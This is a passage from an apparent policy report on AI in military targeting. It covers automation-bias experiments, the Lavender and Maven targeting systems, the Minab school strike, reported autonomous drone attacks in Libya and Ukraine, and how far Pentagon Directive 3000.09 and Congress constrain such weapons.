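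If the tank-hunting munition had a video link and an abort button, the officer would face both kinds of error. If the munition failed to flag an ambulance beside the tank, the officer would have to notice the ambulance unprompted. If it marked a harvester as a tank, the officer would have to trust the video over the label. A more accurate munition would also give the officer less practice at stopping mistakes. At a 1% error rate, an officer would watch about a hundred dives for each one that needed stopping.

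*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger test with a military task. Horowitz is the official whose office rewrote the directive. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They first did five practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. In each of ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or completely hidden. They then usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The adviser was either well tested and trained or still being tested and trained, and its advice was right or wrong at random.

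People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They switched more often than that when the adviser disagreed with them, because advice that agreed gave them no reason to change. The adviser would have disagreed in about half the rounds, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right half the time. If hardly anyone switched when the adviser agreed, people switched in nearly half of all disagreements. They gained nothing on average by switching, but they had no way of knowing that the advice was no better than chance.

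Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people at the bottom of an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience changed their answers on the AI's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people who knew a little and 16% for those at the top. Other effects were small. Harder rounds raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as well tested raised it by 1.7.

Participants in the study switched more often for the human analyst than for the AI when the adviser had been through extensive testing and training. They preferred the AI only when both advisers were still in training. The study therefore doesn't establish a general tendency to defer to machines, and much of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice when a task is hard. Participants had good reason to want help, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely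 better than guessing.

Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for military operators because fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification. But soldiers train for months, and an operator who is good at the task might defer to the software less often. Patriot crews also saw the software's classification before forming their own view, whereas the participants had to give an answer first. That probably made the participants more independent than a real crew, though the experiment did not compare the two arrangements.

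### Review times in Gaza

With a decision-support system, a person approves each target and does not have to react before an incoming missile hits. A problem arises if the software proposes targets faster than people can check them.

The best-known figures come from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published accounts by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The officers said it had marked as many as 37,000 people in the early weeks of the war. One described spending about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

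The Israeli military replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because one describes the rules and the other describes what some officers did under pressure. It is fairly well established that Israel used such software to help find targets and that people approved the attacks. The length of the reviews remains disputed, and the military has not published records of the time analysts spent on each file. A figure for one kind of target in the early weeks also does not apply to every Israeli strike.

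If the officers' figures were right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list did not belong there. Checking that each target was male would have removed only the women among them. Giving an analyst ten minutes for that check instead of 20 seconds would hardly have helped, so what analysts check matters as much as how long they spend on it.

### Maven and the campaign against Iran

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built as part of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, combined 179 data sources on one map. Image-recognition models put a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone pictures. A user can then select it, compare the time, distance and fuel involved for the aircraft or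 missiles that could reach it, order the strike, and watch the result. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems.

Supporters of Maven can argue that it improves human judgment. Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". That is possible, but the comparison it cites covers output and staff numbers, not how many wrong targets the 20 people caught. Commanders can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to attack more targets.

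The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to Central Command figures cited by Vision of Humanity. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons.

Accounts differ on how much the software contributed. The Decoder writes that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A New York Times article, republished in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, describes Claude as working with Maven without directly creating targets. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on every strike.

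Pentagon data that became public in 2024 put the accuracy of Maven's image recognition at about 60%, and below 30% in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Models have improved a great deal since then. But even perfect image recognition would only identify an object as a building or a truck, without establishing that attacking it is lawful.

### The strike on the Minab school

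On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Twenty-five Democratic senators, in a letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), cited reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, including about 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

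The school building had once been inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and it stood less than 100 yards from a base still in use. Satellite pictures show that a wall separated it from the compound by 2016. The school had its own entrance, a playground and a website. In 2019, according to press reports that the senators cite, an American analyst noted that the site seemed to have become a school. But the analyst recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without correcting the database.

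The outdated data is therefore the best supported part of the explanation. A person familiar with the preliminary inquiry said that Central Command had relied on old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Planners can make such a mistake without AI. In 1999 American forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three people. The CIA's director, George Tenet, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were "spread thin", according to TRT World.

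Reporters have also described bad decisions by people. Intelligence officers are expected to check old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency against newer imagery. Anonymous sources told CNN that the databases contained warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed them for "expediency" (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). If that is right, this part of the failure is almost the reverse of automation bias, because the commanders overrode the computer's warnings.

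The targeting software's role is the least settled question. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's investigators found heavy reliance on AI, rushed timelines and misclassification of the site. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. That recommendation is consistent with the Pentagon's position that Maven cannot select targets. The software could have worked as designed, ranking the site highly because a false record described it as a naval facility, and a commander could then have approved the strike.

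It is still unclear whether the recommendation made anyone check less carefully. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but a person can make the final decision without adding anything to it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

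The government had still not published its investigation by late October. A White House spokesperson said in March that the United States "does not target civilians". A US official told CNN that the inquiry needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but the military has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

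Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that American forces broke the laws of war by not taking all feasible precautions, even if nobody meant to hit a school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said forces often relied on outdated imagery, and that a target's first picture and file should only be the start of the work. Few people were available to do that work. Schwartz reports in *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office for preventing civilian harm, and that Central Command had one staff member assigned to the subject when the war started.

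The missile that hit the school was not an autonomous weapon, so Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review of it. On paper, the attack involved far more human control than a launch of the tank-hunting munition would. The people who approved the strike could have learned from the website that the building was a school, while an officer who launches the munition often cannot know what it will find.

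### How long a check lasts, and what it misses

Some arithmetic shows how review time depends on staff and pace. The average time for each target is

minutes per target = reviewers × hours each works × 60 ÷ targets.

Suppose that 20 people, the size of the Maven cell in the exercises, divide 1,000 proposed targets among themselves over a 12-hour shift. They have 14.4 minutes to check each target, or 3.6 minutes if weapons, fuel and meetings take up three quarters of the shift. At the 20 seconds per target that the Israeli officer described, one person could check all 1,000 in under six hours.

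The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve is

targets × share that are wrong × share of those that reviewers miss.

The error rates in the table below, and the shares of errors that reviewers catch, are invented. In the table, 50 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong. Reviewers can see the mistake on their screens in 30 of those cases. The other 20 resemble Minab, because the record is out of date and the screen shows only the record.

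| Case | Time per target | Wrong targets proposed | Reviewers catch | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 20 reviewers, full shift | 14.4 min | 50 | 80% of visible errors | 26 |
| 20 reviewers, a quarter of the shift | 3.6 min | 50 | 50% of visible errors | 35 |
| A glance at each | 20 sec | 50 | 10% of visible errors | 47 |
| 100 reviewers, with new imagery | 72 min | 50 | 80% of all errors | 10 |
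| 20 reviewers, 200 targets, with new imagery | 72 min | 10 | 80% of all errors | 2 |

Reviewers cannot get below 20 wrong targets by looking longer at the same screen, because nothing on it shows that the data for those targets is old. A second reviewer reading the same record would miss them too. Catching them requires checking a newer picture or another source, which takes time, so it also requires more people or fewer targets.

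This calculation does not reconstruct the war in Iran. Central Command may have had far more than 20 people checking targets, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning. The published totals imply about 300 strikes a day after the first day, which would give 20 full-time reviewers 48 minutes for each strike. The weeks of planning make the Minab strike harder to excuse, because the building had been a school for years and someone could have checked it long before the fighting began.

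### Which remedies have evidence behind them

In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people specifically about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong instruction, but no better at noticing problems the computer had missed. Two-person crews made both kinds of mistake as often as people working alone, which is discouraging for armies that rely on a second person's approval. In another of the group's experiments, people made fewer errors when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gives some support to philosophers who consider accountability part of control.

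Evidence for general education about AI is weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's most experienced participants switched least, but the researchers did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. Only 25 of some 9,000 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions, so the estimates for the most knowledgeable people are based on a very small group. Less switching is also not always better, because people who ignore good advice make mistakes too. After the Patriot incidents, Army researchers recommended more expert crews as well as more operator control, according to Armed Forces Journal. Those recommendations were sensible, but they came from an accident review and their effects had not been measured. The Patriot crews had been trained, and what they had been taught was part of the problem.

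The changes Central Command made after Minab rely mostly on interface design. It worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. Analysts also get more public information, of the kind that might have led them to the school's website, and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the main intelligence databases.

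This is a good use of AI, and close to what Ramos wanted after his platoon fired on the wrong location. But nobody has published evidence that the changes reduce wrong strikes, and the databases already contained warnings before the war. Another warning will not help much if a hurried commander can dismiss it as easily as the last one. A stronger design would block the release of a target until someone had compared an old record with a recent picture. The directive's rules on controls would not require such a design, because they do not cover planning software.

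People also need to find out when they were wrong so they can learn to spot similar mistakes. According to Cohen's sources, the military completed two stages of a standard damage assessment within a week of the Minab strike, but by early July it had not ordered the usual third stage, a full review of the intelligence. They said Central Command had also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. An official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

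There is little direct evidence for limits on pace. Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds combined less time with worse pictures, so their results cannot separate the effects of the two. Still, reviewers who must handle five times as many targets in the same period have a fifth of the time for each. A limit would be dangerous for a Patriot crew facing a real missile attack, because they may have only seconds once a missile appears. In that case, people can supervise by deciding beforehand when to switch on automatic fire and which airspace to keep clear.

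A limit is much less of a disadvantage when the target is a building. Commanders have some reason to hurry at the start of a war, when the enemy's ships and launchers may soon scatter. But a naval building or a school that has stood for years will still be there tomorrow.

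## What happened when weapons selected their own targets

People approved the strike on the Minab school, but in a few other attacks since 2020 a machine reportedly chose the target. The best-known cases are from Libya in 2020 and from Ukraine, near Bakhmut in about 2024 and in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, treats the two Ukrainian cases as established and uses them to argue for a treaty. The reports behind those two cases are less certain and describe quite different weapons.

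### Locking on and searching

Human operators choose the targets for most of the "AI drones" in Ukraine. An operator watches the drone's video and marks a vehicle. The software records what the vehicle looks like, finds it in each new frame and steers the drone towards it, even if the vehicle moves or the radio signal drops. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that such drones still depended on people to tell targets apart.

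A drone travelling at 100 km/h that locks on from 300 metres away flies itself for about 11 seconds. A child could run into the road in that time, but the operator has at least seen the vehicle and its surroundings. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this drone is semi-autonomous, like a homing missile.

When a drone searches an area, nobody sees the target before the attack. People load the drone with pictures of the terrain, a route, and software trained to recognise certain kinds of object. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with the pictures. When it arrives, it looks for an object that matches its training and attacks it. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, describes Russian drones of this kind in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, and says they need no satellite navigation. A drone that flies 30 km at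 100 km/h arrives 18 minutes after launch, by which time different people may be standing at the target.

Radio jamming explains much of the shift from locking on to searching. A drone often loses its signal when it flies low near the target, and locking on lets it reach the target without the signal. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking*, Russia added image tracking to the Molniya, a cheap attack drone made of plywood and foam, for this reason. But the operator needs a working video link to find the target first, so locking on doesn't help if jamming cuts the link 10 km away. To get around this, designers can either trail a fibre-optic cable behind the drone, which limits its range, or let the drone find the target itself.

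Removing the radio also makes a drone harder to detect, because it transmits nothing. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces had to shoot down the newest Molniyas, since the drones had no signal to jam.

But a person can still choose some targets when the enemy jams the radio link. A bridge stays where it is, so a drone that navigates by pictures can hit one that a person chose from a map the day before. An army needs drones that search for targets mainly when the targets move or their exact position is unknown. A rule could therefore allow drones to navigate without a radio link and still forbid them to select targets. Under that rule, the army would lose some chances to hit vehicles behind the enemy's jammers.

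### Libya, March 2020

In March 2020, forces loyal to the Turkish-backed government in Tripoli were driving back the army of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from eastern Libya. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces a UN expert panel's account of the retreat from a year later. The panel said that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. The panel also said the autonomous weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition".

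The panel's wording does not show that a machine had hunted people by itself for the first time, although some journalists read it that way. Its "or" leaves open which weapon carried out which attack. Operators can also fly the Kargu-2 by hand, and a drone that can attack without a link to its operator may still have had one that day. The panel said that Haftar's troops suffered "significant casualties" from the two kinds of weapon together. It did not specify whether the autonomous ones had killed anyone, as Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) points out, although Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) says the experts implied that they probably had.

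The manufacturer, STM, has made conflicting statements about whether the drone can attack autonomously. Before the UN report, it described the drone as using machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. Afterwards, it denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Neither statement is conclusive, because a company has reason to exaggerate a weapon's abilities while selling it and to play them down once the UN takes an interest.

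Whether the Kargu-2 was semi-autonomous or autonomous in Libya depends on facts that nobody has established. It was semi-autonomous if an operator picked a truck and the drone steered itself into it, but autonomous and unsupervised if it searched for trucks or soldiers without a link to an operator. Somebody decided to send it after a retreating army, but any target description, area or time limit they set is unknown. The Libyan case is therefore weak evidence that a machine has selected a person to kill, and it provides no evidence of how accurately machines do so.

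### Near Bakhmut, about 2024

What the drones allegedly did is clearer in the Ukrainian case. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who now runs the drone company Aero Center, described a test to New Scientist in June 2026. Ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area that people had chosen and then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", according to SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026). From then on they had no video feed or other link. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones reportedly killed two Russian soldiers, and his company has not repeated the test.

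If this is accurate, the drones were autonomous and unsupervised, and their operators had decided much less than the officer with the tank-hunting munition, who specifies one model of tank. Kokhanovskyy's operators specified a place and left the drones to attack whatever they found there. The instruction could be lawful only if they had good reason to believe that everyone in the area was an enemy fighter, and even then some of those fighters might have been wounded or trying to surrender. Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones whose pilots were watching them on video, but no pilot would have seen a soldier raise his hands to one of these ten drones.

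The evidence for the killings is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that a manufacturer "confirmed" them, but he also made the original claim, and he sells drones. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to, because its official position is that it does not field such weapons. The drones sent back no pictures, so the figure of two deaths must come from another source, perhaps a reconnaissance drone.

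The date is also uncertain. AVBrief gives 2024, while SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut took place in 2023, and by mid-2024 the Russians were attacking there. Kokhanovskyy may have meant a smaller local operation. The story is plausible, since the technology existed and he had little reason to invent a test that embarrasses his own government, but it is one man's account, given about two years later.

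### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the findings.

The operators had apparently sent the drone to that petrol station, where it was supposed to pick out propane tanks by itself. The Insider reports that it failed to steer around a nearby building and blew up before reaching the tanks. The three people died because a drone carrying explosives crashed near civilians, not because its software mistook them for propane tanks, so better target recognition would not have saved them. A piloted drone could have crashed in the same way, although a pilot might have seen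 the wall or the people.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But according to The Insider, they also selected the petrol station, so investigators can ask them why they attacked a petrol station in a city and what they expected to happen to its customers. His description fits the Bakhmut test better, because people there chose only the area.

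Several pieces of evidence suggest that the drone was autonomous. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and this one's group of about six transmitted no radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was controlling them by radio, but it does not show that they chose their own targets, because a drone flying to a fixed point on a map needs no antenna either. A drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable also needs no antenna. Russia has reportedly made Molniyas of that kind, though investigators would expect to find the cable in the wreckage.

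Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia identified it from photographs and said that it does not sell the part in Russia, though resellers do offer it. The computer could run either image recognition or navigation software, so the claim that the drone selected its target depends mainly on what was in the computer's memory. The memory was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Outsiders can check the experts' account much less easily than they can check a photograph of a circuit board.

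The Times also did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed the computers inside, so the case about the drone that killed them depends partly on its resemblance to the other two.

Other reports of autonomous Russian drones make the account more believable. According to Gryshyn's *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time* (2026), Ukrainian units shot down autonomous Molniyas near Zaporizhzhia in late June, and Russia typically launched up to ten at a time. Russia had also tested an earlier drone, the V2U. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* cites Ukrainian engineers who found no parts for an operator's link in captured V2Us. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026)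 reports an interview in which Beskrestnov said V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

But these sources are less independent than they look. Nearly all the technical findings come from Ukrainians, whose country is at war with Russia, and several outlets quote the same man, Beskrestnov. The label "artificial intelligence" is also unreliable. StateWatch's *"Molniya" with AI* (October 2025) found that the "AI" in an earlier Molniya was a video tracker. However, a tracker would be of little use in a drone without an antenna, because no operator could mark a target for it.

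The Zaporizhzhia drone's class under the Pentagon's definitions is debatable, though news reports call it "fully autonomous". It was not operator-supervised, since nobody could stop it. If it could attack only the propane tanks at the petrol station its operators had chosen, they had arguably selected a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous, like the Ukrainian drones that picked among parked bombers in Operation Spiderweb. If it would have attacked any propane tank it came across, it was autonomous. To settle this, investigators would need to know how far from the station the software could search for targets.

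Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces are also testing AI that selects targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks. The testing he described appears to conflict with the defence ministry's rule that a person must verify every target, unless the ministry exempts tests.

### Why ships' guns caused less alarm

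Navies have let guns select their own targets since about 1980, with far less controversy. The table compares the Phalanx gun with the drones in the two Ukrainian cases and with the imaginary tank-hunting munition.

| Weapon | What it treats as a target | Surroundings | Time without human input | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | A fast object approaching the ship | Usually open sea | Seconds for each engagement | Yes, the crew |
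| Bakhmut drones | Reportedly anything in the chosen area | The front line | From the switch to "Terminator mode" until impact | No |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | Reportedly propane tanks | A city | The whole flight | No |
| Tank-hunting munition | One model of tank | Whatever is in the square | Up to 30 minutes | Only with a working link |

Few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, so the gun can work from a crude description of its target. Propane tanks are ordinary civilian objects, and recognizing one, even perfectly, does not show that attacking it is lawful. A description that covers people is worse, because the difference between a soldier who is fighting and one who is surrendering may be the position of his arms.

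Even defensive weapons have gone wrong when something other than a missile was in front of them. In 1991, during the Gulf War, the American frigate Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship Missouri released chaff, strips of material that confuse radar. The gun fired at the chaff and several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody was hurt. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both airmen ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 fit the same pattern.

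The age of the operators' information at the moment of impact probably matters more than how long the weapon has been running. A crew may leave Phalanx in automatic mode for a long time, but the gun stays on the ship, where the crew can watch the same sky on its own radar and switch the gun off when a friendly helicopter approaches. The people who launched the Zaporizhzhia drone learned nothing more about the petrol station after the drone left.

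The Harpy does not fit a simple division between defence and attack. It searches an area as the newer drones do, but it looks for radar emissions, which are much easier to tell apart from anything civilian than a fuel tank or a human figure is. This supports the Red Cross's proposal to restrict targets by type, and suggests that a rule against all offensive autonomous weapons would be less precise.

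### The missing error rates

Nobody can calculate an error rate for any of the three cases. For Libya, the number of autonomous attacks is unknown and may be zero. For Zaporizhzhia, there are rough figures for the size of some launches, but no total and no list of what the other drones hit. Near Bakhmut, there were reportedly ten drones and two deaths, but it is unclear what most of the drones did. Even if all ten had attacked only enemy soldiers, the sample is so small that the true share of wrong attacks could still have been as high as 26%, at a 95% confidence level. These numbers don't support claims that such weapons will spare civilians, or that they will kill more of them.

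Casualty statistics do not help much either, because they categorize weapons by range, not by whether a person or a machine selected the target. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counted at least 372 civilians killed in the country in October 2026, according to its *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Short-range drones killed or injured 562 civilians in September, according to EconoTimes' *UN Says Ukraine Civilian Casualties Rose 85% in September* (2026).

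Three deaths are very few beside such totals. Fedorov says that drones carry out over 95% of all battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In the great majority of drone attacks described so far, people still choose the target. But the three deaths include only those that investigators could find. They reached the wreckage in Zaporizhzhia because it fell in a city that Ukraine controls. If a similar drone kills someone behind enemy lines, the army that launched it may never know, and the other side may take it for an ordinary drone.

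Wreckage gives investigators a biased picture. A drone that explodes as intended destroys most of the evidence, so they learn most from drones that failed to explode. According to Small Wars Journal, a weapon without a data link may also leave no operator's log or video, which makes an unlawful attack harder to prove and easier to deny.

To calculate an error rate, researchers would need a record of every launch in autonomous mode, including those in which the drone crashed or found nothing. For each launch, they would need the software version, the target description, the area and time limit, and an independent finding of what the drone hit and who was nearby. They would also need to know what the drone encountered but did not attack, because a drone that ignored 500 tractors and hit one has a much lower error rate than a drone that hit the only tractor it encountered. For comparison, they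 would need the same information about human-piloted drones in similar places.

An army could collect some of this even under jamming. It could save copies of the software, the target list and the boundaries before launch, and send a second drone to film the area afterwards. It is harder to reconstruct which objects the weapon detected and rejected, because the only record is usually on board when it explodes.

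## Can the Pentagon bind itself, or must Congress do it?

An army that launches autonomous weapons is usually the only body that can keep records of their use, and it may not want anyone else to read them. In the United States, the main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon writes it, decides which weapons it covers, and can grant exceptions. The directive firmly constrains the manager of a drone programme, because a weapon that needs senior review cannot go ahead without the reviewers' approval. It constrains the department's leaders much less, since they can waive the review or rewrite the directive. How far it binds them depends largely on whether outsiders can find out what they have done and hold them to account.

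### How many weapons have gone through the review

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that officials had been "tight-lipped" since the 2023 update about which weapons had gone through the review and what the results were. The defence act for fiscal year 2025 required the secretary to send Congress's defence committees a list of the lethal autonomous weapons the department had approved or deployed. The first list was due by 31 December 2025, but no figure from it seems to be public.

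The reason for the silence is unclear. Perhaps very few weapons need the review, since homing missiles, ships' guns and early prototypes do not. The department may have approved some weapons in secret. Or developers may be limiting their weapons, or describing them, in ways that keep them in the semi-autonomous class.

Publishing only the totals would help outsiders distinguish between these explanations and would reveal very little to an enemy. If reviewers had considered 20 weapons and sent six back for changes, that would be some evidence that the checks matter. If they had approved all 20 as submitted, the review might be a formality, or developers might have fixed the problems beforehand with the working group's help.

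### Replicator as a test case

In August 2023, seven months after reissuing the directive, Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It received about $500 million in its first year. Officials named some of the weapons chosen, including the Switchblade 600 loitering munition and a version of Anduril's Altius. They also named two small scouting drones, but kept some other choices secret.

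By the deadline in August 2025, the programme had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands. Press accounts blamed unreliable equipment and designs that were too slow or expensive to build in quantity. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin started a second phase in September 2024 to defend bases against small drones.

Hicks said that Replicator would follow the Pentagon's policies on AI and autonomous weapons, and that a person would always be responsible for the use of force. Officials did not publicly identify any Replicator weapon that had gone through senior review. But the operator of a Switchblade picks the target on a video screen and can call off the attack, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from that review. The department could therefore have bought thousands of them under the label of autonomy, without any senior review, and still have followed its rules.

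The software was more likely to raise the question. In November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit hired three companies to write software to coordinate hundreds or thousands of drones. An operator cannot pick a target for each of 1,000 drones in a few minutes. If an update let the swarm divide an area among its members and attack any tank they found, the drones would become offensive autonomous weapons and need the review, even if their airframes, cameras and warheads had not changed.

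Replicator therefore shows neither that the Pentagon evaded its own rule nor that the rule worked under pressure. It is weak evidence against some officials' claim that the review slows the Pentagon down, because the reported causes of the shortfall were engineering and manufacturing problems.

Replicator's successors will be a harder test. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon has requested about $55 billion, took over Replicator's work in 2025. Hegseth wants an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar headquarters. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* describes the committee's proposal and more than $1 billion in extra money for uncrewed vessels. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version would handle training, doctrine and operational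 use. Reviewers rely on doctrine and training when they assess whether operators can exercise enough judgment, so the command that wanted a weapon would also produce much of the evidence for approving it.

Growth on this scale could overwhelm the reviewers even if everyone meant to follow the rule. If the new organisations brought forward 100 weapons a year that needed senior review, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would each eventually face about 200 reviews a year, because they take part in both rounds. That is nearly four a week on top of their other work. They would have to delay weapons, sign whatever their staff recommended, or ask for waivers.

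### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from more than 90 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying this would remove redundant work. In 2026 the Pentagon requested a budget that would cut the office's funding by two thirds, the Arms Control Association reported.

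These cuts leave fewer people from outside a programme to check whether its trials were realistic and whether the results support its claims, even if the services, which run most operational tests themselves, hold as many trials as before. That is a serious loss for autonomous weapons, because someone has to make sure that the tests included farm vehicles, bad light and an enemy who uses disguises.

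The cuts also show a limit of legislation. Hegseth could not abolish the testing office, which exists by statute, but he could leave it with too few people to do its job well.

Besides requiring the 90-day rewrite of the directive, the June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing to ensure "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models". Basumallik and colleagues compare this with a slower process that Congress had already ordered. Under the fiscal 2026 defence act, a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems already in use. A model that arrived under the October deadline could therefore be in use for more than a year before the standard assessment was due.

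Even then, the compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year. That includes Maven but would exclude a targeting tool serving a single headquarters cell of 20 people, even if they used it to choose hundreds of targets.

The memorandum contains other restraints besides its requirement that AI be controllable. One purpose of the yearly review of the directive is the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. A yearly review could tighten the rule after an accident. It could also leave designers unsure which version of the rule a weapon must satisfy when finished, because development may take several years.

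### What Congress learns about waivers

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act also requires the Pentagon to report waivers to Congress. Within 30 days of granting one, the department must send the defence committees a written notice that describes the weapon, gives the reason for the waiver and estimates how long it will last. The notice must be unclassified, though officials can attach a classified annex. Lawfare says the section gives Congress some view of the department's legal analysis.

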